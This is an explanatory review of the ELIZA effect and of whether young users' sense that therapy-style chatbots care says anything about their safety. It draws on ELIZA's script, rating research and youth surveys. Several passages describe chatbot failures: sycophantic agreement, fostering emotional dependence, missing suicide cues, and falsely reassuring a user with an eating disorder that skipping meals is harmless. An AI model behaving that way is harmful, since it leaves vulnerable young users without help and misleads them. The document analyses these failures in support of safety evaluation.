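# The ELIZA effect in therapy-style chatbots: does the empathy young users perceive say anything about safety?

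## ELIZA, the ELIZA effect and today's therapy-style chatbots

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding, feeling or care to a computer program because of how it converses. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the mid-1960s. The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. The effect is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human.

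Many young people now talk to chatbots about loneliness, anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and they often describe the chatbot afterwards as caring. A therapy-style chatbot is any chatbot that someone uses for emotional support, whatever its maker intended. Parents, clinicians and regulators who hear such descriptions have to decide whether they are evidence of anything beyond the user's impression, especially of whether the chatbot would respond well to a young person in danger. ELIZA is a useful place to start because its rules are short enough to read in full, so we can compare the impression it gave users with how it worked.

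### How ELIZA produced a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that ran on a shared IBM computer and that people conversed with through a typewriter. ELIZA was a general mechanism for matching and rearranging text, and its replies depended on a script, a separate set of keywords and rules. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist whose method has the therapist reflect a client's statements back and give little direction.

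Each keyword has two kinds of rule. A decomposition rule is a template that splits a sentence into numbered parts, with "0" standing for any number of words, including none. A reassembly rule builds a reply from those parts and fixed wording. A keyword may also have a rank, a number that determines which keyword ELIZA uses when a sentence contains several.

One line from the conversation Weizenbaum published illustrates most of ELIZA's procedure: "I need some help, that much seems certain." The program reads from left to right and looks up each word. "I" is a keyword, and the script immediately replaces it with YOU so that the reply will refer to the user. Neither "need" nor "help" is a keyword. Because the program has already found a keyword when it reaches the comma, it deletes everything after the comma, leaving YOU NEED SOME HELP.

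The program then tries the templates that belong to "I", in order. In the script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, the first is (0 YOU (*WANT NEED) 0), meaning any words or none, then YOU, then either WANT or NEED, then any words or none. The sentence fits, with part 1 empty, YOU as part 2, NEED as part 3 and SOME HELP as part 4. The first reassembly rule for this template is WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT 4, so the program prints "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME HELP". It also marks that rule as used, so the next sentence that fits the template will get the next rule on the list, WHY DO YOU WANT 4.

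The script applies this template without regard to what "help" means. The same template fits "I want to die", with TO DIE as part 4, and by the printed rules the reply is "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO DIE". The third reply on the list would be "SUPPOSE YOU GOT TO DIE SOON". The script has no keyword for death, injury or danger, and its keyword ranks don't track urgency. The highest rank, 50, belongs to "computer", "machine" and "machines", so a phrase that mentions a computer gets a reply about computers, whatever else is in it.

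The script has sympathetic replies for only four words that express distress. One template under "I" looks for SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED or SICK somewhere after YOU ARE, and its replies include "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5", where 5 stands for the matched word. Because the template allows any words before the listed one, "I am not depressed" also fits, and the rules again produce "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". The program does not track how the user is doing, so a tenth mention of sadness counts for no more than the first.

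When a sentence contains no keyword, the program uses a stock remark ("PLEASE GO ON") or something it has stored. If MY is the highest-ranking keyword in a phrase, the program keeps a rearranged copy for later use. In the published conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and the reply links it to a much earlier remark that the user's boyfriend had insisted on the visit. The reply is a saved string that happened to come up, though it looks like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that it is also the only reply in that conversation connected to earlier context. Each of the others responds to the line just before it, and readers supply any continuity they perceive.

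The printed account is a reliable guide to the real program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers restored the original code from Weizenbaum's archives and ran it with the 1966 script, after correcting the script's typing errors. The program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum chose therapy as the setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, and that it protects the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood" whether or not it is true. His preferred test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, rather than just keep a conversation going,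 and ELIZA could not pass it. He wrote that one of the program's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding, and that "a certain danger lurks there". The danger is fairly concrete for someone in distress, because a listener that hides its failure to understand gives them no cue to look for help elsewhere.

### What Weizenbaum reported about users

The 1966 paper contains very little about users. Weizenbaum wrote that "some subjects have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many, who they were or what he had told them. In the same passage, he outlined experiments that would have produced better evidence, either by degrading the program's performance step by step or by telling subjects they were talking to a machine and finding out what the conversation led them to believe about it.

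In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA solely for such experiments and never meant to build a chatbot. He bases this on the title of Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper and on an archived draft outline, which discusses how people can feel understood when only a fragment of what they said has got through. Shrager is inferring Weizenbaum's motive, and Weizenbaum later gave a historian a simpler explanation, that he had been looking for a setting in which ignorance would not spoil the illusion. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person communication, and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel took an interest in why such exchanges feel authentic, but Shrager reports that Garfinkel's work on the question was never published. A modern experiment has since used ELIZA again.

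The best-known anecdote, about the secretary, appears in the 1967 paper, nine years before the book that made it famous. She had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding. But it is a single incident, told by the program's author without the secretary's own account, and it supports less than he concluded, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't expect to understand them. In later retellings, she is outraged to learn that he could read the logs, a detail missing from the 1967 account.

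According to a less famous but probably more important passage in the same paper, first-time users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. So some of what looked like belief was cooperation that the experimenter had asked for. Sherry Turkle, the sociologist who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", noticed in the 1980s that many users went further and avoided questions they knew the program couldn't handle.

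By 1976, in the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum's language was much stronger. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him as startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and as concluding that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". (Berry dates the second remark to 1967, but it comes from the book.) Weizenbaum gives no counts and describes no method for these remarks, and "delusional" is an odd word for people like the secretary, who knew they were typing to a program. A more modest claim is still plausible, that people can respond to a program as though it cared while knowing what it is. If that is right, a notice telling users they are talking to an AI will not remove the effect.

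Khullar's *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?* quotes three psychiatrists who wrote in a psychiatric journal in 1966 that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system". They added that the human therapist would remain, to help design and operate the system. One of them was Kenneth Colby of Stanford, who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work. Weizenbaum's first response, in 1967, was mild. He noted Colby's plan, said psychotherapy was not his field, and predicted that technical problems would delay the idea for a very long time.

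Nine years later, Weizenbaum's objection was moral. In a passage from his book, which Fjeldsted reprinted in a Danish manual for a home-computer version of ELIZA, he wrote that a helper must take part in the other person's experience of a problem and come to understand it through "his own empathic recognition". He had not imagined that "even one practicing psychiatrist" would want technique to replace this. He and Colby disagreed about what makes help possible. Colby's proposal depends on whether patients get better, while Weizenbaum's objection is about what the helper experiences, so a patient's feeling of being understood would not settle either question.

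The phrase "ELIZA effect" does not appear in either of Weizenbaum's papers from the 1960s. Berry cites a 1995 definition by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who described people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols" produced by computers. As a simple example, he gave a cash machine that displays THANK YOU, which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

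### What language models change

Hofstadter's definition depends on how much understanding it is "warranted" to attribute to a program. For ELIZA, the printed script shows that this is close to none. A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to continue large amounts of text and then train further towards replies that people judge to be good. It computes its answer from the content of the conversation so far. It can register the "not" in "I am not depressed", and it can recognise a possible suicide risk in a message about saying goodbye and giving away belongings, even though no single word names the danger. The models of 2026 do not fit Shrager's description in a 2024 footnote, which said that language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation turns in a new direction.

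The ELIZA effect therefore needs a wider definition than seeing understanding where there is none. Here it means attributing understanding, feeling or care to a program because of how it converses, whether or not the attribution is correct. A teenager who says that a chatbot understands may mean several things. The teenager may mean that it followed the story, which is often true, or that it feels concern, which its wording alone cannot establish. The teenager may also be counting on it to do the right thing if things get worse that night, which is a prediction about behaviour that a tester can check.

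ELIZA's illusion also had a limit. Weizenbaum observed that a speaker will excuse strange replies for a while, but that their image of the partner may collapse when they have to excuse too much. Users of DOCTOR could reach that point within minutes by stepping out of the patient's role. A fluent language model rarely gives a reply absurd enough to make users question their impression of it, even when it handles a particular risk badly. Because these models reply more sensibly than ELIZA did, the impression of care is better founded than it was in 1966, but also harder for users to correct.

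### Four kinds of chatbot

Rule-based therapy apps are ELIZA's closest descendants. Clinicians write the replies in advance, and the program chooses among them based on the user's menu choices or a rough classification of what the user typed. Woebot, which led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, was the best-known example. A reviewer can read every possible reply before release, but the app is likely to miss anything its writers didn't foresee.

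In a purpose-built generative app, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, a language model writes the replies, and the developers train or instruct it for mental health support. Nobody can read all the replies beforehand, so any assurance about safety has to come from testing a sample of conversations.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not designed specifically for therapy. A young user may get homework help from a model and tell the same model about self-harm an hour later. The model's behaviour depends on its general training and on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message.

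Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI give the model a persona, often a friend or romantic partner, and invite the user into a continuing relationship. Their makers have a commercial interest in users coming back, which may not match the users' interest in getting better.

These kinds of chatbot overlap. A user can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play a therapist, and a companion persona may present itself as one. But a good trial of a rule-based app is weak evidence about a companion app, even if users rate both as equally caring.

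### Perceived empathy and safety properties

Those marks measure perceived empathy, which is how far a user or reader feels that a chatbot understands and cares. Researchers usually ask for a rating from either the person who had the conversation or someone who reads the replies afterwards. A safety property, by contrast, is a feature of a system's behaviour that someone can test without asking users how the conversation felt. Six safety properties matter most for a vulnerable young person.

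- Crisis detection is recognising signs of suicide, self-harm or other acute danger and responding to them, including when the user only hints.
- Sound advice is accurate and suits the person's age and condition. A diet plan may be harmless for one user and dangerous for another with an eating disorder.
- Clinical boundaries require that a chatbot does not pose as a clinician or take on treatment that it cannot deliver, and that it directs the user to a human being when the problem calls for one.
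- Resistance to sycophancy means not agreeing with or flattering users against the evidence or their own interest, for instance when a user insists that the family would be better off without them.
- Avoiding emotional dependence means not fostering a reliance on the chatbot that displaces other people or is hard to stop. Transcripts can reveal the encouragement, but only follow-up over time can reveal the dependence.
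- Privacy covers who can read what a user discloses, how long the provider keeps it, and what else the provider does with it.

DOCTOR's own record on these is uneven. It has no crisis detection. It cannot give bad advice because it gives none. It oversteps clinical boundaries in a small way, since one of Weizenbaum's scripted replies to a user who reports feeling happy or better is "HAS YOUR TREATMENT MADE YOU 5", where 5 stands for the user's own word. Anyone can learn all of this by reading the script, but no one could have guessed it from the secretary's wish to be alone with the program.

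## When a user's rating could be evidence of safety

Users' praise is evidence that a chatbot is safe only if safe chatbots get high ratings more often than unsafe ones do. A parent who hears such praise also needs to know how people rate unsafe chatbots, and researchers have rarely collected that information. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) notes that most earlier evaluations of language models measured accuracy, factuality or general user satisfaction, and very few examined clinical safety.

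### How much a rating should change an opinion

Statisticians express the strength of a piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio. Here, that is the probability that a user calls a chatbot caring if it is safe, divided by the probability that a user calls it caring if it is unsafe. Multiplying the odds of safety before hearing the rating by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(caring | safe) / P(caring | unsafe)

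Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of users of a safe chatbot and 85% of users of an unsafe one call it caring. The ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06. A parent who thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then hears one user call it caring, should raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to about 51%. The praise is weak evidence because users of the unsafe chatbot give it almost as often. If the figures were 9% and 8.5%, the ratio would be the same and the evidence equally weak.

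The parent would learn more from a complaint than from praise. With the same numbers, 10% of users of the safe chatbot and 15% of users of the unsafe one do not call it caring, so hearing from one such user should lower the probability that the chatbot is safe from 50% to 40%. Praise could also be evidence of danger, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever users believe may please more of them than one that sometimes objects. If 90% of users called the unsafe chatbot caring and 85% said the same of the safe one, the ratio for praise would fall below one, and praise would be slight evidence that the chatbot is unsafe.

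Thousands of ratings would easily distinguish a chatbot that 90% of users praise from one that 85% praise. That would be enough to identify the safe one if every safe chatbot scored 90% and every unsafe one 85%, but scores also vary with a chatbot's persona, style and audience. Suppose that safe and unsafe chatbots are equally common, and that their scores are normally distributed around averages of 90% and 85%, each with a standard deviation of five points. Then a chatbot whose score is known to be exactly 90% has only a 62% probability of being safe, and more ratings of that chatbot can't raise that probability.

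The real percentages have to come from research, and the existing ratings are a poor basis for them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of 15 studies comparing the empathy of chatbots and clinicians, found that 14 used unvalidated measures, such as a single question written for the study. The raters included clinicians, psychology trainees and stand-ins for patients, who may not judge a reply as a distressed teenager would. Empathy scores may also stay the same when safety changes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no difference in measured empathy between generations of GPT models, though their crisis detection and advice safety differed.

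### Failures too rare to affect an average

Most conversations with a chatbot contain no emergency, so average ratings mostly reflect how it handles ordinary ones. If one conversation in 100 contained a sign of risk, a chatbot that missed half of these signs would fail in 0.5% of all conversations, and one that missed 5% would fail in 0.05%. Even if users noticed every miss and took a full point off their rating, the two chatbots' average ratings would differ by only 0.0045 points.

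A researcher needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two averages at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of one point, that is roughly 800,000 ratings per chatbot, or about 80 million if users noticed only one miss in ten.

A researcher could instead write 200 scenarios that each contain a risk sign and run them on both chatbots. Chatbot A would miss the risk sign in about 100 and chatbot B in about 10, a difference far too large to be chance. VERA-MH is an existing test of this kind. Clinicians and an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric) rate how a chatbot handles suicide risk, without asking users how they felt. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks VERA-MH against human judgement. *EMPATH* (2026) describes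 a benchmark with 19 separate scores, so a chatbot can do well on empathy and badly on crisis detection or sycophancy.

Ratings would work much better if researchers could collect them only from conversations that contained a risk sign. The expected difference would then be 0.45 points, and about 80 ratings per chatbot would be enough. But someone would first have to identify those conversations, which means doing the safety assessment anyway. The users whom the chatbot failed most badly might also be the least likely to rate it.

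### What a user can notice

The example assumed that users notice when the chatbot misses something, but often they can't. A teenager who mentions giving away a favourite possession, and gets a friendly reply about generosity, may not realise that a trained listener would have asked about suicide. A chatbot can comfort someone with an eating disorder by falsely telling them that skipping meals is harmless. Emotional dependence can grow over months even when every conversation feels good.

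Some failures are in parts of an app that most users never open. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026), three clinical psychologists inspected six AI-powered apps, including Wysa and Replika. The apps averaged 24.9 points out of 65 for crisis support, and the best scored 40.3. Crisis resources were often hard to reach from the chat, and several apps relied on outside websites with broken or inaccessible links. Someone who has never needed a hotline has no reason to try the link, and can honestly rate such an app as excellent. The exact scores deserve less weight than the broken links, which anyone can check, because the scoring scheme is new, its two authors were among the three psychologists, and one of them works for a vendor in the same field.

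Users are good judges of other failures, such as a reply that is cold, irrelevant or insulting, or a chatbot that forgets what they said a minute ago. These failures matter for safety too, because a person who feels insulted may stop asking for help. A low rating can therefore be a useful warning, consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a complaint counted for more than praise.

### Three different comparisons

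"Users who feel understood do better" compares users of one chatbot. They all use the same program, so differences in their ratings come from differences in the users and in what they talked about. A hopeful person may both rate the chatbot highly and recover sooner, without either causing the other. Even if the link is causal, a parent can't use it to judge whether this chatbot is safer than another.

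A parent, school or regulator choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the one people find most caring is also the safest. Testing this requires an average rating and a set of safety results for each chatbot. Each chatbot counts as one case, so a study of two chatbots has only two cases, even if it includes ten thousand users.

A comment such as "It was being kind when it asked about suicide" concerns one moment in a conversation, while an overall rating blends many. A user may like most of a chat but dislike the direct question that made it safe, or find the most dangerous reply the most soothing. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy* reports that counsellors on human helplines tended to be more empathic towards callers at higher risk of suicide. If chatbots respond in the same way, their warmest replies will tend to go to the users at greatest risk, even though the warmth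 didn't cause that risk.

Comparing users of the same chatbot can also give the opposite result from comparing chatbots. Among the users of each of two chatbots, those who feel most understood may be the most likely to accept a referral, even if the chatbot with the higher average rating offers referrals less often. Researchers in both medicine and teaching have tested whether higher ratings go with better results.

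### Patient ratings and health

Comparisons between patients usually show a weak positive link between experience of care and improvement in health. Black, Varaganum and Hutchings (2014), in *Relationship between patient reported experience (PREMs) and patient reported outcomes (PROMs)*, matched questionnaires from about 10,000 people in England who had a hip replacement, a knee replacement or a hernia repair. The correlation between experience and health improvement was 0.1 to 0.2, so experience accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in improvement. Hip patients who said they were "much worse" after surgery rated their experience at 6.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for those who were "much better".

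The link with safety was stronger. A patient whose experience score was one standard deviation higher had 28% to 36% lower odds of reporting a complication, depending on the operation. But the complications were wound problems, urinary problems, bleeding and drug reactions, which patients can notice. Having a complication may also have led patients to rate their care lower. The result is good evidence that ratings can reflect visible harm, but it provides little evidence about harm that patients can't see.

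Mathiassen and Arnesen (2024), in *User satisfaction with child and adolescent mental health services*, studied a group closer to the young users of chatbots, 233 young people at a Norwegian hospital's mental health service. Their satisfaction explained 4% to 5% of the variation in how much their self-reported difficulties changed over six months. Satisfaction did not help predict change as rated by clinicians, but that finding may rest on parents' answers, because the published table has no values for the correlations between young people's satisfaction and clinicians' ratings. Parents' and children's satisfaction were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.08 at most, which is a reason not to use a parent's impression of a chatbot in place of the child's. The service received 3,091 referrals over the period, so those who answered may have been unusually willing or content.

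A much-cited American study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), points the other way. It used a national survey of 51,946 adults, with death records for 36,428 of them. After adjustment for health and other differences, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death and 8.8% higher health spending than the least satisfied quarter. Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments with little benefit and some risk, which would be a medical version of sycophancy.

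The association between satisfaction and mortality is better supported than the explanation that pleasing care harms patients. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), the same group found a 57% higher risk of death in a sample of 92,952, but only after adjusting for health status, and only among women. Xu and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed the original data and found the link for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link for deaths it could have prevented. If pleasing but harmful care were the cause, one would expect roughly the reverse. They also found that more than half of the respondents had moved to a different quarter of the ratings within a year, so one year's rating is a weak basis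 for predicting deaths several years later. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors whose patients received more low-value care did not get better ratings. A more likely explanation is that some seriously ill people rely on their doctors and appreciate them. Chatbot designers shouldn't cite the 2012 result as proof that pleasing people harms them.

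Reviews that pool many such studies lean positive, though less clearly than they used to. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, covered 55 studies and found consistent positive links between experience, safety and effectiveness. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* puts the results at 77% positive, 22% showing no association and under 1% negative. (The last figure can't be a share of 55 studies, since a single study would be nearly 2%, so the percentages presumably count separate associations within the studies.)

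*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) looked at safety alone and included 30 studies. Seven found consistent positive links, six found none and 17 had mixed results. No study found that worse experience went with better safety. All six studies that found no link had measured only overall satisfaction, and King and colleagues suggest that specific questions, such as ones about communication, may detect safety problems better. That is plausible, but five of the seven consistently positive studies had also measured only overall satisfaction. King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies took place in mental health care. They also work for a charity that provides patient surveys, which is a possible conflict of interest when they recommend better surveys.

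### Student ratings and learning

Research on teaching is a closer match to the comparison between chatbots, because researchers have often compared the teachers being rated. In a multisection study, many groups of students take the same course with different teachers and sit the same final exam. Researchers then check whether the groups that rated their teacher more highly also had higher average marks. The exam measures learning without relying on how the students felt about the teaching.

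Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned. He concluded that students judge teachers fairly well, and universities cited the study for decades. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) showed that much of the correlation came from very small studies. Two of these compared only five groups each and found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Studies that small reach statistical significance only when the correlation is very large, and journals prefer to publish significant results.

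Across 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between students' ratings of teaching and their learning, which fell to 0.12 after a correction for the effect of small studies. In the 34 studies that took account of students' earlier ability or knowledge, the correlation was 0.16 before the correction and −0.06 after it, with a margin of error that includes zero and extends up to 0.07. They concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. That conclusion gives most weight to the 34 studies, which is reasonable because able students may both score well and enjoy the course, but readers who prefer the full set have grounds for believing in a small link. Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, reported a weighted correlation of only 0.13, although Uttl and colleagues reject the calculation because it treated Cohen's entire meta-analysis as a single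 study.

A correlation is easier to judge as a probability. If teachers' ratings and exam results both follow a normal distribution and have correlation r, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen teachers also has the better exam results with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That probability is 64% at Cohen's correlation of 0.43, 54% at 0.12 and 50% at zero. If the correlation between chatbots' ratings and their safety were 0.2, a parent who picked the higher-rated of two chatbots would get the safer one 56% of the time.

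Neither field settles whether users' ratings of a chatbot are evidence of its safety. Exams measure something that happens to every student, but suicide risk arises in few conversations, so ratings are probably less informative about chatbots than about teachers. But chatbots may also differ from one another more than teachers do, and users might notice some of what is wrong with a very bad one.

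### How feeling understood could make people safer

Perceived empathy, which the argument has so far treated as a sign of safety, may instead be one of its causes. A young person who expects scorn may never mention self-harm, and a chatbot can't respond to a risk it hasn't been told about. Someone who feels understood may also be more willing to call a helpline or tell a parent when the chatbot suggests it.

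Medicine gives this idea some support. In the surgical study, communication with doctors and nurses and trust in them were the aspects of experience most closely tied to improvement. The perioperative primer cites research in which more satisfied patients followed treatment plans better and more often intended to keep follow-up appointments. King and colleagues suggest that respectful treatment encourages patients to speak up about problems, though their review did not test this.

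The idea also exposes a weakness in safety tests that use simulated users. Researchers or a language model play the user, and the script usually makes sure that the risk comes up, whereas real users decide whether to mention it. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of users at risk tell a warm chatbot, that it recognises half of these disclosures, and that half of the users it then refers accept. It gets 15% of the users at risk to help. A cooler chatbot recognises 95% of disclosures, but only 40% of users at risk tell it and only 40% accept the referral, so it also gets about 15% to help. A test of recognition alone could strongly favour the cooler chatbot, even though both get about the same share of users to help.

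Still, the warm chatbot in this example is effective only because it recognises half of the disclosures. If it recognised none, users would confide in it without getting help, and some might feel that, having told the chatbot, they didn't need to tell a parent. Perceived empathy can therefore contribute to safety and still be a poor measure of it. A high rating might indicate that people will talk to the chatbot, but evaluators still have to test how it responds to what they disclose.

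An experiment could test the causal claim by randomly assigning users to a warmer or a cooler version of one chatbot, with identical rules for recognising risk and making referrals and with human supervision for everyone. Researchers would confirm that users of the warmer version felt better understood, then count how many users in each group disclosed a risk and how many reached a helpline, a clinician or a trusted adult, including those who stopped using the chatbot. The perioperative primer points out that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, so medicine has had to rely on observation. Varying a chatbot's wording is easier to do and to defend. Experiments that measure only disclosure to chatbots test only the first step towards getting help.

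Even a clear positive result would not show that ratings can identify the safer of two products, because the experiment would vary only warmth. To test that, researchers would need ratings and independent safety tests for a few dozen chatbots, including some that fail the tests. The ratings would have to come from the kind of young people who use these chatbots.

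## Surveys and interviews with young people

Young people's accounts are the best evidence of why they turn to a chatbot when distressed and what they hope to get from it. They are weaker evidence of whether the chatbot handled the conversation well, because the researchers who collect them seldom see the conversation. It is also unclear how many young people use chatbots this way, with published estimates ranging from under 3% to 25%.

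### How many young people use chatbots for support

RAND, a research institute, asked Americans aged 12 to 21 similar questions in two surveys in 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025) reports that 13.1% of the 1,058 people surveyed in February and March had at some time gone to generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) reports a figure of 19.2% among 1,009 people surveyed in November, equivalent to about eight million Americans. The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the original gives early 2025, so the rise took less than a year.

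Some of that rise may come from the wording, because the second survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and many teenagers are stressed about homework. The share of all young people who asked for such advice at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second, so most of the additional users were occasional ones. As a share of users, those asking at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Most of the additional users were also under 18. Use among people aged 18 to 21 rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, while the published percentages imply that use among those aged 12 to 17 roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. That calculation is rough because the first survey had only 147 respondents aged 18 or over.

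A third American survey produced a lower figure for teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Of these, 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might well answer yes to RAND's question about feeling nervous but no to Pew's about emotional support.

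Among adults, the use of chatbots for emotional support also varies with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use them this way, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those aged 65 or over.

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. Of 24,132 students in secondary schools and colleges in England, only 2.7% reported such use in the past year. Their mean age was 14, which explains part of the gap. Timing explains little of it, since they answered between February and May 2025, around the same time as RAND's first respondents. Embarrassment is also an unlikely reason, because the survey was anonymous and the students took it at school.

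The main reason is probably how the question was worded. The English researchers asked which kinds of mental health support students had accessed, and listed AI alongside websites, school staff and specialist services. A 13-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not count that as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that this framing made their estimate conservative.

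| Survey | When | Ages | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | Feb–Mar 2025 | 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Feb–May 2025 | Mostly 11–18 | Accessed AI for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sep–Oct 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
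| McBain and colleagues, second survey | Nov 2025 | 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | 18–29 | Ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 20% |

Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 surveyed in England and Wales had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. That is about nine times the share in the English school survey, and a difference of a year or two in average age could not plausibly account for the gap. Until researchers agree on what counts as support, a percentage means little unless readers know what question was asked.

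### Who uses them most, and who knows about it

Findings on who uses AI for support are more consistent across the studies. In the English survey, students with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to use it. Students who had ever harmed themselves had 39% higher odds of using it than those who had not, after adjustment for other differences, and students who were often lonely had 58% higher odds than those who were not lonely. The odds were more than twice as high among transgender and gender-diverse students, and more than three times as high among Asian students as among white students.

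American results are similar. In RAND's second survey, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% overall. Among Pew's teenagers, 21% of Black respondents had used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of white respondents. The difference between the sexes is less certain. RAND found that girls and young women had about twice the odds of using chatbots this way as boys and young men, but Pew found that boys and girls used chatbots for much the same purposes.

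Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on chatbots. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also reports a link between how young Americans use chatbots and their mental health. Neither report shows that chatbots make people unhappy, since unhappy people have more reason to look for help. But the findings do mean that signs of danger will come up more often in these conversations than a designer would expect from teenagers in general.

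Most of these users have other sources of help, but the other people involved often don't know that the young person is using a chatbot. Of the 662 English students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also used something else, and 46.1% had been in contact with formal services such as health or social care. In RAND's second survey, 63.3% of users had told no one about their use, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a Belgian survey, included 42 first-year psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health and had also been in treatment. Thirty-five of them had not told their therapist.

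Fear of disapproval may be one reason young people don't mention these conversations, since 58% of the parents in Pew's survey said they would not be comfortable with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot. A parent or therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't correct bad advice, which leaves the young person's own judgement as the only check on it.

### How many call the advice helpful

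Most users surveyed said the advice was helpful. In RAND's two surveys, the share was 92.7% and then 91.7%, with the second figure made up of 25.0% who said "very helpful" and 66.7% who said "somewhat helpful". The share was lower among the English students, at 55.9%, with 31.4% saying neither helpful nor unhelpful and 12.8% saying unhelpful.

Much of this gap probably comes from the answer options. RAND's respondents could choose only "very", "somewhat" or "not helpful", so someone with no strong feeling had to give a positive or negative answer, and "somewhat helpful" is the polite choice. The shares who gave a negative answer, 8.3% and 12.8%, are much closer. The RAND result is therefore good evidence that few users found the advice useless, but not that nine in ten found it valuable.

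Results for smaller groups are unstable. In RAND's first survey, Black users were far less likely than white users to call the advice helpful, which the researchers thought might reflect gaps in cultural competence. In the second, the analysis included only about 180 users. All 16 Black users among them evidently called the advice helpful, so the statistical model could not produce an estimate for that group.

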